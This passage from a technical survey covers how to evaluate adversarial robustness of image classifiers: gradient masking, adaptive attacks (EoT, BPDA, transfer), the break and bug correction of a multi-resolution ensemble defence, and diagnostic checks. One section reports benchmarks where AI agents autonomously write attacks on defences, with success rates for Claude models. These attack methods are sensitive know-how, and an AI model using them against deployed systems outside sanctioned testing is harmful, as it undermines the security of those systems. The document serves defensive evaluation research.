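The gradient attacks were APGD-CE, targeted APGD and FAB on the single model, and two forms of APGD with EoT on the randomised one. AutoAttack's version for randomised models contains only gradient attacks, so Boytsov and colleagues added Square Attack, which broke just eight more images.

The transfer attack succeeded on both. It ran APGD on the bare classifier and then fed the resulting images to the complete model. This worked because the front end barely changes an image. The 18.2% is still an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, with a sampling error of 3.6 points.

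Boytsov and colleagues present good evidence of gradient masking but don't identify the exact mechanism. They traced the gradients of one model and found no infinite values. The gradients had not vanished either, since only 10% to 30% of the entries were smaller than 0.01. The front end did make the largest values ten to a hundred times larger.

That would fit a surface with very fine ripples. For example, a front end might turn a colour value x into x + 0.001 sin(5000x). This changes the value by at most 0.001, about a quarter of 1/255, but the slope varies between −4 and 6. An attack that follows the true gradient therefore often moves in the wrong direction. Treating the slope as 1 everywhere avoids this problem.

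### What A³ could miss

A³ contains only gradient attacks on the margin loss, and it also chooses its starting points using gradients of the logits. Yet it found a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on all five masked models in the first table, although AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Varied starting points were evidently enough to find usable gradients on those models.

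Liu and colleagues did not test A³ on k-winners-take-all or front-end models, where it would probably do worse. The single ResNet-18 with a front end kept 75% accuracy under AutoAttack's gradient attacks but only 1% under Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. A³ would compute its gradients through the same front end. Its starting points might help it find more adversarial examples than APGD did, but it has no gradient-free search.

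ADI would also have few successful attacks to learn from. On the adversarially trained front-end model, AutoAttack's gradient attacks succeeded on only 14 of about 476 correctly classified images. If A³'s first restart did about as well, ADI would learn its signs from a dozen or so successes, too few to detect anything but a strong bias.

Discarding images by loss fails on such a model for a different reason. Gradient attacks left 92.4% of the images correctly classified, but the transfer attack showed that at most 15.2% are robust, so at most one in six survivors was robust. OSD drops one in five survivors before the third restart, so even with a perfect ranking it would discard some breakable images.

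Within A³ itself, discarding these images might make little difference, since more gradient steps would probably have failed on them too. It matters if the evaluator then adds another kind of attack, which should run on every image that A³ failed to break, including those that OSD dropped.

Running Square Attack on every survivor would cancel most of A³'s savings, because it needs up to 5,000 forward passes per image, while A³ needs about 680 on an ordinary model. A random sample of 100 survivors would take at most 500,000 passes, about a ninth of what A³ used on the most robust CIFAR-10 model. Such a sample would almost certainly have exposed the problem on M4, where Square Attack broke 45% of the survivors. It would have been much less useful on the randomised front-end models, where the attack broke fewer than 2%.

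## What do attacks written for one defence find that standard ensembles miss?

Some defences add randomness, process the input, reject suspicious images or run extra computation at test time. An attack written for one of these defences can lower measured accuracy tens of percentage points below AutoAttack's figure. Attacks written for ordinary adversarially trained models find almost nothing that AutoAttack misses. A fixed ensemble is designed for cases where the model always computes the same differentiable function and any wrong label counts as a success. When either condition fails, the ensemble's attacks maximise the wrong function, and running them for more steps doesn't correct that.

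### When a wrong label isn't enough

When a defence includes a detector, the altered image has to get a wrong label and also pass the detector, but a standard attack is designed only to get the wrong label. A stronger attack can do worse than a weaker one, because it may produce unusually confident predictions that the detector rejects. Yao and colleagues found that one detector-based defence kept 6.25% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 3.07% under a weak form of PGD that avoided such predictions. Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced the same defence's accuracy to 0% with an attack designed by hand.

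Some defences add dummy classes, which are outputs that stand for no real category. A standard attack tries to make any wrong class score higher than the true one, and a dummy class is the easiest to raise. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* explains that this is then counted as a successful attack even though the defence has not failed.

Input processing often removes the gradient. Attackers usually get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real processing step in the forward pass but uses the gradient of a smooth approximation in the backward pass. Yao and colleagues tried three approximations on several defences. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent for two of them, under 50 steps of APGD-CE.

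| Stand-in for the processing step | Thermometer encoding | JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|
| Identity (pretend the step does nothing) | 18.5 | 9.6 |
| One small learned layer | 8.9 | 10.3 |
| Two learned layers | 3.7 | 14.9 |

The stand-in that works best for thermometer encoding, a defence that recodes each colour value, works worst for JPEG compression. An attack that always used the same stand-in would therefore be using the wrong one for at least one of these defences.

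### Random answers

A randomised defence can give different labels to the same image. A gradient from one random draw is noisy, so attackers use Expectation over Transformation (EoT), which Athalye and colleagues applied to randomised classifiers. If t is a random transformation of the image, then

∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇f(tᵢ(x)), summing over n random draws.

Averaging n gradients divides the noise by the square root of n but multiplies the computation by n. AutoAttack's version for randomised models averages 20 gradients at each step, which leaves about 22% of the noise in a single gradient. Averaging 200 would leave about 7% but take ten times as much computation.

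Randomness also makes it harder to say when an attack has succeeded. Suppose a model mislabels an image on 10% of random draws. An attack that checks the image 20 times has an 88% chance of seeing at least one wrong label, even if it never improves the image. Counting that as a break makes the model look too weak. But if the evaluator saves the image and tests it again with new randomness, the label will usually be right, and the model may look too strong because the attack stopped at the first wrong label.

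*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) criticises AutoAttack for accepting an image after one wrong answer. It proposes evaluating each candidate 20 times and keeping the one with the lowest accuracy. It also finds that AutoAttack's randomised version is weaker than 20 steps of PGD with ten draws per step. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) reports accuracies above 83% under the randomised version, higher than under its own tailored attack or a basic EoT attack.

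A³ would have the same problem, and its two adaptive rules could make it worse. Adaptive direction initialization (ADI) might learn starting directions from attacks that succeeded by chance, and discarding by loss (OSD) would rank images by a loss that changes each time the model runs.

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) questions whether randomness protects a model at all or only makes it harder to test, since attackers have overcome many random defences.

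### Defences that compute at test time

Some defences run an optimisation for every image they classify, either to "purify" the image or to adjust the model. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal et al., 2022) examined nine of these and found that all nine were less robust than reported. The table shows six, tested on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Accuracies are in per cent, and the last column shows how many times longer the defended model takes to classify an image.

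| Defence | Reported | Re-measured | Same classifier without the defence | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised purification | 51.02 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 518 |
| Score-based purification | 69.71 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 176 |
| Reversing attacks with a contrastive loss | 63.83 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 407 |
| AID-purifier | 52.65 | 43.8 | 49.3 | 40 |
| Neural ODE layer | 57.76 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 2 |
| Anti-adversary | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 8 |

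Four of the nine, including three in the table, made a robust classifier slightly less robust.

Even a gradient-free attack such as Square Attack can fail against the anti-adversary defence, which changes each image to make the classifier more confident in the label it already predicts. This almost never changes the label, so it adds no robustness, but it flattens the loss so much that neither PGD nor Square Attack can make progress. Under RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted label, accuracy was 66.6% with or without the defence. Adversarial examples made for the undefended classifier lowered accuracy to 63.7% in both cases.

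The evaluators of the neural ODE layer misused AutoAttack. They ran it on the underlying classifier and fed the resulting images to the defended model. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image when it finds no adversarial example, so most of these images were unaltered. Accuracy on this test was 60.9%. When Croce and colleagues instead transferred the images with the highest loss, including failed attempts, accuracy fell to 52.2%.

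The inventors of score-based purification had approximated the gradient, although they could have computed it exactly. Croce and colleagues attacked the defence with the exact gradient, averaged over 200 draws, and measured half the accuracy the inventors had reported.

Exact gradients are harder to get for diffusion purifiers, which add noise to an image and then remove it in many random steps with an image-generating model. The reported accuracy of one such purifier, DiffPure, was 70.64% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a later estimate of 45.83%. In *Keep It Real* (2025), an attack on a diffusion purifier left 69% accuracy because its gradients, obtained through a separate network, barely helped. An attack that differentiated through the whole defence left about 28%, but it took two days on two data-centre graphics cards.

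Memory is another obstacle, because an ordinary backward pass stores the result of every purification step. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) recomputes these results when the backward pass needs them, which gives the exact gradient with much less memory.

### Ensemble everything everywhere

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, introduced a defence with reported robustness close to that of the best models, even though it needed no adversarial training and only one forward pass per image. Attacks on the defence also produced changes that people could recognise, such as cat-like features when the target was "cat". Robust models often have this property, so it looked like evidence that the gradients were meaningful.

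The defence has three parts:

1. It makes copies of the image at several resolutions, adds random noise to each, and applies other random changes, for example to contrast and colour.
2. It trains a small classifier on each of several layers inside the network, so that every layer produces its own logits.
3. It combines these logits with a rule called CrossMax.

CrossMax subtracts each layer's highest logit from all of that layer's logits. It then subtracts, for each class, the highest remaining value across the layers. Each class's final score is its k-th highest value, with k = 3 in the released code. Here is an invented example with three layers and k = 2:

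| | Cat | Dog | Deer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits from layer 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Logits from layer 2 | 4 | 3 | −3 |
| Logits from layer 3 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Average | 3.3 | 4.0 | −0.7 |
| CrossMax score | 0 | −1 | −2 |

Averaging would give "dog" because of one very confident layer, while CrossMax gives "cat". CrossMax makes it harder for a single fooled layer to determine the answer, but it also hides information from an attacker. Cat's lead over dog depends only on two logits in layer 2. Small changes in the other seven logits don't affect it, so the gradient doesn't show how to fool layers 1 and 3. When the order of the values changes, the lead can suddenly depend on a different layer.

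Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, plotted the defence's loss around an image and found a surface full of spikes. Most of the spikes disappeared when the researchers kept the random draws fixed. They also ran the original evaluation on a modified model in which every image was known to have an adversarial example, and the evaluation found one for only 60% of the images.

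They then attacked the defence in steps, using only known techniques:

- They ran ordinary PGD for 500 steps.
- They replaced CrossMax with a plain average, attacked that easier model, and transferred the images to the real one.
- They averaged the gradients over several random draws (EoT).
- They took the transferred images and continued with a few PGD steps on the real defence. CrossMax still masked the gradients, but the images were now close enough to a mistake for the search to work.
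- They repeated this fine-tuning several times and tested the results with new randomness.

The table gives accuracy in per cent on 100 test images. All rows except the last come from the first version of the evaluation.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| With transfer from the averaged model | 32.6 | 22.2 |
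| With EoT | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| With fine-tuning | 19.8 | 12.5 |
| With restarts, as first published | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| Final result after correction | 11 | 14 |

On CIFAR-10, replacing CrossMax lowered accuracy by 21 points, more than any other step. It is also the step a general ensemble is least likely to include, because someone has to identify which part of the model is hindering the attack. A³ varies where a search starts, but it would still compute every gradient through CrossMax.

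### An attack that broke the rules

The near-zero results in the first version were wrong. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) traced them to a bug in the restarts. The attack limited the changes in each round to 8/255, but measured them from the previous round's output instead of the original image. The total change was about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 30.5/255 after four. With 20 rounds it could reach 160/255, or 20 times the limit. One published example had an easily visible change of 83/255.

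Fort found the bug while trying to reproduce the attack with code that tracked the size of the changes. Zhang confirmed the bug by email on December 10, 2024, and Tramèr, the senior author, acknowledged it publicly two days later. The corrected attack still reduced accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100.

The corrected CIFAR-100 figure is higher than the 12.5% first reported after fine-tuning alone. The bug may therefore have affected fine-tuning too, because that step also started from already altered images. However, a gap this size could be due to chance in a sample of 100.

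Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value only if every altered image obeys the threat model. A bug like this one can push the measurement below the true value, and code written for one defence has had fewer users to find its bugs than a standard tool has.

Fort argues that the defence keeps some real robustness, and reports a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version with 54 layers in the ensemble. This doesn't conflict with the corrected 14%, which is for a weaker version. Fort's figure is also an upper bound on robust accuracy, from an attack by one of the defence's inventors.

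Fort also showed a lecture audience two successfully attacked images, and most people agreed with the model's new labels. For example, they saw an altered image of a house as a road. If the image now looks like a road, it makes little sense to call the new label a mistake. But two images and a short list of possible answers can't show how often this happens. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model can have gradients that make sense to people without being robust, although robust models often have such gradients.

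### Can a program find the right attack?

Zhang and colleagues needed no new ideas to break this defence, and Tramèr and colleagues found the same in 2020. Researchers rarely wrote attacks tailored to their own defences in 2017 and nearly always did by 2020, but many reused an attack that had defeated an earlier defence. Tramèr and colleagues succeeded with simpler attacks, often by targeting one or two weak components and choosing a loss that rises only when the attack gets stronger.

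When the parts of an attack are already known, a program can try combinations of them. Yao and colleagues built a tool that does this, although Tramèr and colleagues thought that writing an attack for one defence couldn't be automated. The tool is called A³, like Liu and colleagues' ensemble, but is a different method.

The tool begins by changing the network. It tries removing each removable layer or replacing its gradient with a stand-in, and keeps the version that is easiest to attack. It then searches for up to three attacks to run in sequence:

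1. It tries 64 combinations of attack, settings and loss on 100 images, using earlier results to choose the next combination.
2. It keeps the best quarter, doubles the number of images and tests again, until one combination remains.
3. It adds that attack to the sequence and repeats the search on the images that are still unbroken.

Choosing one attack this way takes at most 11,200 attempts on single images. Trying all 64 combinations on 10,000 images would take 640,000.

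The table shows six of the 24 defences in their test, including four of the ten on which the tool clearly beat AutoAttack. Robust accuracy is in per cent, and the tool's times include its search.

| Defence | AutoAttack | Yao and colleagues' tool | AutoAttack, minutes | Tool, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 60.04 | 60.01 | 706 | 945 |
| The same model with random rotation | 49.53 | 41.99 | 255 | 1,362 |
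| Feature scattering | 36.74 | 37.11 | 381 | 1,028 |
| Energy-based classifier with two masking layers | 15.27 | 5.24 | 261 | 825 |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training (ε = 4/255) | 64.91 | 17.70 | 157 | 3,828 |
| Adversarial training with a detector (ε = 0.03) | 77.64 | 26.87 | 101 | 864 |

The fourth row shows the benefit of changing the network. Under AutoAttack, the energy-based classifier had an accuracy of 5.15% without its masking layers and 15.27% with them. By removing one of those layers, the tool brought the accuracy almost back down to 5.15%.

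The two largest gains needed more computation than usual. On k-winners-take-all, the tool left 63.56% robust accuracy under its normal time limit, barely better than AutoAttack. It reached the 17.70% after Yao and colleagues raised the limit to 30 seconds per image for each attack. On the detector, three attacks left 39.54% and eight left 26.87%, compared with 31.6% for the best attack by the detector's inventors.

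On five leading adversarially trained models, the tool improved on AutoAttack by at most 0.08 points. Liu and colleagues' A³ did slightly better on the two models in the table that both teams tested, reducing robust accuracy to 59.98% on adversarial weight perturbation and 36.31% on feature scattering. On such models, running a familiar attack more thoroughly helps more than looking for a new one.

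The tool could partly make up for a missing building block. An attack called NES was known to reduce another k-winners-take-all model's accuracy to 0.16%. When Yao and colleagues removed NES from the tool, it found a substitute that reduced the model's accuracy to 2.31%.

### AI agents as attackers

A language model that writes code can create attack components that aren't on a fixed list. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can break image defences by themselves. It includes 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. The agent receives the defence's code and 1,000 images, and has to return altered images within the permitted radius. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images falls below half its clean accuracy.

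The agent works through four tasks, much as a person would. It gets the model to run, makes it differentiable, tries one gradient step, and extends that into a full attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the first round of tests on real code, completed the first task for 31 of the 51 published defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the fourth for 11. Many failures therefore had little to do with adversarial examples. Agents broke none of the 16 defences written in an old version of TensorFlow, a programming library, because they kept calling functions that version didn't have.

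When an agent got a working gradient that pointed in an unhelpful direction, it never correctly identified a fix. In one case, the agent had written a replacement gradient that returned only the sum of the input pixels.

The conference version (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) has newer results from July 2025. The figures are percentages of defences broken.

| Attacker | Simplified defences | Published defences |
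|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75 | 13 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (earlier version of the paper) | 54 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79 | 30 |
| Several agents combined | 87 | 37 |

The best result on published code rose from 21% to 37% within a few months, although part of the gain came from combining agents. The models these agents used are now far weaker than the best ones, so current agents would probably do considerably better. A perfect score is probably impossible, because some defences in the collection use adversarial training, and a robust model can keep more than half of its clean accuracy under any attack. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents have already found stronger attacks on language models than the published ones.

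Agents are also cheap to run. In the first round, an attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, and a full run over all 75 took between 24 and 56 hours on one graphics card. But a failed attempt is weak evidence that a defence is robust, since the agent may have been unable to run the code.

### More weaknesses found, less comparable results

Tailored attacks take experts a lot of time to write. Yao and colleagues' tool automates part of this work, but its search alone took nine to thirteen hours on each of the five leading adversarially trained models.

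The results are also hard to compare. If one expert reduces a model's accuracy to 45% and another uses a different attack to reduce a different model's accuracy to 50%, the difference may be due more to the experts' effort than to the models. Croce and colleagues found that the most effective attack differed from one test-time defence to the next, so using the same attack on all of them would not have been fair either. RobustBench avoids the problem by excluding randomised models, models with zero gradients and models that optimise at test time. This makes its rankings more consistent, but it leaves out many of the defences on which AutoAttack is least reliable.

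For the remaining models, the standard test misses little. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that tailored attacks kept breaking new defences for more than a decade, while adversarial training held up in tests. It also notes that adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean inputs, scales poorly to large models and doesn't protect against kinds of change that the training didn't include.

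## How can an evaluator tell that an attack has failed?

An evaluator can often show that an attack has failed, but never that it has found every weakness. The simplest check is to look for results that a working attack couldn't produce. More demanding checks involve inspecting the search as it runs, or trying the attack on a model whose weaknesses the evaluator already knows.

### Results that should be impossible

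Robust accuracy has to fall as the permitted change grows. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5, an attack can turn any image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. With no limit at all, the attack can swap the image for one of another class, so accuracy has to reach zero. If it levels off higher, the attack is failing. This is one of five warning signs of masked gradients in a list by Athalye and colleagues. The others are:

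- A larger radius doesn't lead to more broken images.
- One large step works better than many small ones.
- An attack without gradients works better than one that uses them.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 points or more, finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.

Carlini and colleagues add a check on whether the attack ran for enough steps. Extra steps should never weaken an attack, and doubling the number of steps should fool the model on hardly any more images. If doubling fools it on many more, the original run was too short.

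*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports these signs in classifiers for voting data. On one classifier, APGD's success didn't rise steadily with the radius, and two others had zero gradients. The paper attributes these problems to rounding errors in models that are almost completely confident in their predictions.

An evaluator can also accidentally hide a warning sign by carrying forward the best result from smaller radii. Those results remain valid because a change that fits inside a small radius also fits inside a larger one, but keeping them produces a smooth curve even if the attack itself got worse. *When Normalization Selects the Sign* (2026) reports such a curve but also keeps the separate runs, where the loss didn't rise steadily with the radius in 5 of 40 cases.

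Passing the checks proves little, and Carlini and colleagues call the items on their own checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient". *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* reports that Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left a randomised CIFAR-10 model with 81.81% accuracy, while AutoAttack's randomised version left it with 76.63%. The paper describes this as the expected order when gradients are informative. But Carlini and colleagues warn that randomness defeats most gradient-free attacks, so Square Attack might have done worse than AutoAttack even if the gradients were poor.

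*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample to the five signs. Parametric noise injection adds random noise inside a network, in amounts learned during training, and shows none of the five. Popovic and colleagues trained 16 versions on ImageNet. Every version was more robust than the same network without noise under ordinary PGD, but less robust under PGD with EoT. For one ResNet-50 at 4/255, the noise seemed to raise robust accuracy from 50.94% to 60.60% under ordinary PGD, but accuracy was 44.50% under PGD with EoT.

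Another cheap check compares the gradient with a slope measured directly. For a small step η in a direction v,

[L(x + ηv) − L(x − ηv)] / 2η

should be close to v · ∇L. *DRIFT* (2025) applies this to its own ImageNet defence, using ten random directions per image. It finds mismatches of roughly 0.001 to 0.01 and concludes that the gradients aren't masked. If these are absolute differences, they are weak evidence. The median gradient has a length of 1.67, and a random direction through about 150,000 colour values picks up only about 0.004 of that, so the mismatch could be as large as the slope itself. Even a perfect match would show only that the gradient is correct at that point. A correct gradient can still lead an attack the wrong way, as it does on rippled or imbalanced losses.

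### Indicators inside the search

Gradient-free attacks take many queries and can also fail. An evaluator can instead monitor the gradient attack for signs of failure. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) defines six indicators and pairs each with a fix.

| Indicator | When it fires | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or can't be computed | Approximate the gradient of the faulty step (BPDA) |
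| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points very close to the image | Average over random draws or nearby points (EoT) |
| Silent success | The search passed through an adversarial example but returned a point that isn't one | Return the best point |
| Incomplete optimisation | At least 1% of the total improvement in the loss came in the last ten steps | Take more steps or larger ones |
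| Transfer failure | The result fools a stand-in model but not the real one | Attack the complete defence with a suitable loss |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | Change the loss |

The evaluator checks for unavailable gradients and unstable predictions on about ten images before the main run, because either problem would make that run pointless. The evaluator runs the unconstrained attack last, and about ten images are enough for that too.

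Pintor and colleagues found that silent success was a common programming error. The PGD code in four widely used libraries returned the last point of the search even when an earlier point had fooled the model. On a k-winners-take-all model, this error hid adversarial examples for 23% of the images.

The table shows robust accuracy in per cent for five of the defences they re-tested, using 100 images each.

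| Defence | Original attack | Indicators that fired | After the fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95 | Unavailable gradients, unconstrained failure | 1 |
| k-winners-take-all | 67 | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 9 |
| Random input transformations | 32 | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation | 0 |
| Ensemble of diverse networks | 48 | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 0 |
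| Deep neural rejection (a detector) | 75 | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 3 |

Pintor and colleagues chose most of these defences because other researchers had already broken them, and they set the thresholds using the same models, so the test was easy in one respect.

False alarms are a bigger concern. When Pintor and colleagues ran APGD on six published robust models, the unconstrained-failure indicator fired on all six, and they called those evaluations unreliable. Yet for what appears to be one of these models, trained with adversarial weight perturbation, AutoAttack, A³ and two other strong attacks give accuracies within 0.06 percentage points of each other at the usual radius. The indicator fired on three or four images out of ten for that model, but on only two out of ten for max-margin adversarial training, where accuracy is about 50% under APGD and 41% under A³.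 Apparently, an attack may get stuck far from the original image but still work well within the small ball around it, or the reverse.

An attack may have failed even if none of the indicators flags a problem. Pintor and colleagues compare their indicators to software tests, which can find known kinds of bug but can't show that a program has none.

### Planting adversarial examples

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test an attack on a problem with a known answer. Their usual procedure for each test image is as follows:

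1. Draw 999 random points well inside the ball and one point at a corner of it, as far from the image as the threat model allows.
2. Run the image and all these points through the defended network, stopping before its last layer.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes, so that it separates the corner point from everything else. Rescale its logits to match the range of the original ones.
4. Run the evaluator's attack on this new classifier. The corner point is an adversarial example, so a good attack should find it or another one.

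An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images.

The test also needs the right difficulty. Even random guessing will find an adversarial example if the new boundary leaves a large region of them, while a good attack may miss a tiny region. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore start with the hardest version of the test and make it easier until the attack succeeds almost every time. They then compare the attack's score with that of a random search using about as many queries. If the scores are close, passing the test is not evidence that the attack works well.

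The original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defences failed the test. Stronger attacks had already broken nine of those defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues then broke the other two. In one case, the attack found only 4% of the planted examples because some layers of the network kept changing while the attack ran. Fixing this and raising the number of steps from 20 to 75 let the attack find all of them, and the defence's robust accuracy dropped from 60.15% to at most 1%.

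The other defence was a detector, which needs two versions of the test. In the regular version, the planted example has to get past the detector. In the inverted version, the attack has to find an example that the detector rejects, which exposes attacks that ignore the detector. The original attack scored 26% on the regular version and 63% on the inverted one. A new attack scored 99% and lowered the defence's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

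Two flawed evaluations passed the planted test. One used a sound attack but gave it the model's predicted labels instead of the true ones, so the attack sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The planted test can't catch this because the new classifier always starts with the right answer. The other evaluation was of feature scattering, where random search succeeded on more than 75% of the images and the researchers couldn't make the test hard enough. This matters because PGD overestimates this model's robust accuracy by about 18 points.

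The two-class design also misses attacks that may fail on a real model because they keep pushing an image towards an unsuitable class. The test has only one wrong class, so such an attack could pass it and still fail on the real model.

An attack that fails the test can still be useful. Four of the improved attacks broke the defences they targeted but scored below 95%, which suggests that stronger attacks on those defences may exist.

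Strong attacks can miss adversarial examples that are known to exist. *SoundnessBench* (2024) plants such examples in models to test programs that try to prove robustness, and keeps only those that both AutoAttack and PGD (with 1,000 restarts and 5,000 steps) miss. Of its 26 models, 22 have at least seven of these examples.

In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) gave wrong labels to 1% of the training images, choosing images close to the decision boundary. They then checked whether PGD could make the trained model predict the right labels. On an adversarially trained model, PGD succeeded for 91.10% of the images the model had learned to mislabel, while its ordinary attack success rate was 36.82%. This reveals weak spots in the model, but both figures come from PGD, so comparing them can't show what PGD misses.

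### Following the path of an attack

Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every step of 20-step PGD attacks on three small networks for Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothes. One network was trained normally, and the other two were trained adversarially, one with a radius of 0.1 and one with a radius of 0.2. The average losses of the two adversarially trained networks rose similarly and ended only 0.052 apart, although their robust accuracies at a radius of 0.2 were 8% and 68%. Durgule concludes that neither the loss curve nor gradient alignment (how closely successive gradients point in the same direction) measures robustness, and that the number of steps before the first wrong label separates the models much better.

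The data support only part of this. Durgule recorded the curves at a radius of 0.1, where the two networks had nearly equal robust accuracies of 73% and 75%, so similar loss curves are expected. The abstract describes gradient alignment as similar too, but at the first step it was 0.76 for one network and 0.20 for the other. The number of steps to failure clearly distinguishes the ordinary network, which usually failed at once. It can't distinguish the other two by much at that radius, because about 85% and 89% of their correctly classified images survived.

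The study is also small, with one dataset, one network design and 3,000 images per model. None of its three models was a known case of gradient masking, so it can't show whether any of these measurements would reveal a failing attack. Steps to failure seem unsuited to detecting one, because when the model never misclassifies an image, the measurement is the same whether the model is robust on that image or the search is stuck.

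### A cheap screen for masking

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) argues that yes-or-no checklists don't measure the degree of masking, and proposes numerical metrics that require little computation. In *AUTO-ART*, Talluri (2026) claims that a screening tool detects 92% of masked models and runs about 30 times faster than AutoAttack.

The evidence is too weak to rely on either the threshold or the detection rate of Talluri's tool for detecting masked gradients. The tool's main signal is the average length of the loss gradient, and it treats anything above 0.1 as suspicious. This signal would miss a model whose gradients have vanished, because the model would score close to zero. Talluri chose the threshold so that the tool would detect at least 92% of 12 masked setups, so the detection rate isn't an independent result. The main text doesn't identify those setups. Of ten RobustBench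 models, the signal flagged the two with the lowest robust accuracy, but Talluri gives no separate evidence that either one masks its gradients.

The timings are also inconsistent. AutoAttack takes about 360 seconds per model in one place and 5,420 seconds on the largest network in another. The screen takes about 12 seconds, so it is 30 times faster only by the first figure.

### Checks for an adaptive ensemble

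A³ can also fail through its own adaptive rules. The checks that follow are inferences from how it works.

The evaluator can test the discarding rule by running a longer attack on a random sample of the dropped images. Running 20 restarts of 100 steps on each of 300 images would take 600,000 backward passes, about a quarter of what A³ used on the most robust CIFAR-10 model. If three of the 300 broke, the 95% range for the number of breakable images among all those dropped on that model would still be wide, roughly 13 to 185.

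If more restarts of A³'s own search break the dropped images, OSD discarded them too early. If only a different kind of attack breaks them, the search itself is at fault, and A³ may have missed adversarial examples for the images it kept as well. Sampling separately from the images dropped at each restart would also help, because flat, misleading losses are most likely among those dropped after a single run.

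To test the starting directions, the evaluator can attack the images that survived the first restart with both learned directions (ADI) and random ones (ODI), for the same number of steps, and list the images that only one method breaks. Two ODI runs with different random seeds will also break slightly different images, and that difference serves as a baseline. If the number of images that only ODI breaks is far above this baseline, the learned directions are leading the search away from real weaknesses.

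Another check takes even less computation because it requires no further attacks. The evaluator splits the successes from the first restart into random halves, learns the signs from each half, and repeats this several times. If the halves often disagree about the sign for the true class, that sign is mostly noise.

The indicator for incomplete optimisation can miss an A³ run that stopped too early. It flags runs whose loss is still improving at the end, but A³'s step size shrinks towards zero, so the loss levels off even if a longer run would do better. Rerunning the attack with twice as many steps is a safer test.

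The planted-example test builds a separate classifier for every image. If A³ attacked each one alone, ADI would have no other successes to use, and OSD would have no other images to rank. The evaluator would therefore have to run A³ on all the modified classifiers together. Dropping any image would then certainly be a mistake. The test would be harsh, though, because OSD drops a fixed share of the images not yet broken, even when all of them are breakable.

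## How far can the measured figure be from the truth?

On nine of ten leading CIFAR-10 models, a sequence of 17 attacks gives a robust accuracy within 0.2 percentage points of AutoAttack's. This agreement doesn't limit how wrong both figures could be, because nobody can yet prove how many of the images that survive the attacks are robust on networks of that size. Each figure also applies to only one perturbation size, one distance measure and one set of images, and changing any of these can change it by tens of percentage points.

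### Seventeen attacks in a row

Xie and colleagues started with their Probability Margin Attack (PMA) and added 16 other attacks one at a time, counting an image as broken if any attack broke it. The added attacks were versions of PGD, APGD and targeted APGD with different loss functions, plus margin decomposition and FAB. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent for four of the ten models.

| Model | AutoAttack | PMA alone | First five attacks | All 17 | Change from AutoAttack |
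|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked | 71.10 | 71.10 | 71.01 | 71.00 | −0.10 |
| Mixture of two networks | 68.06 | 68.43 | 67.58 | 67.07 | −0.99 |
| Fourth-ranked | 67.75 | 67.72 | 67.60 | 67.57 | −0.18 |
| Sixth-ranked | 66.59 | 66.80 | 66.56 | 66.52 | −0.07 |

On nine of the models, the full sequence lowered AutoAttack's figure by 0.07 to 0.18 percentage points, or 7 to 18 images in 10,000. The last twelve attacks broke at most five more images on any of these models.

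For the mixture of two networks, by contrast, the last twelve attacks broke 51 more images, and the fifteenth attack still broke new ones. More attacks would probably lower that model's figure further.

### When agreement means little

All 17 attacks follow gradients, so the seemingly reassuring results on the other nine models don't rule out a weakness that gradient-based attacks all miss. Adding more attacks of this kind wouldn't reveal it.

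Suppose that two attacks break n₁ and n₂ images, with m images in common. If the attacks were independent, the total number of breakable images would be about

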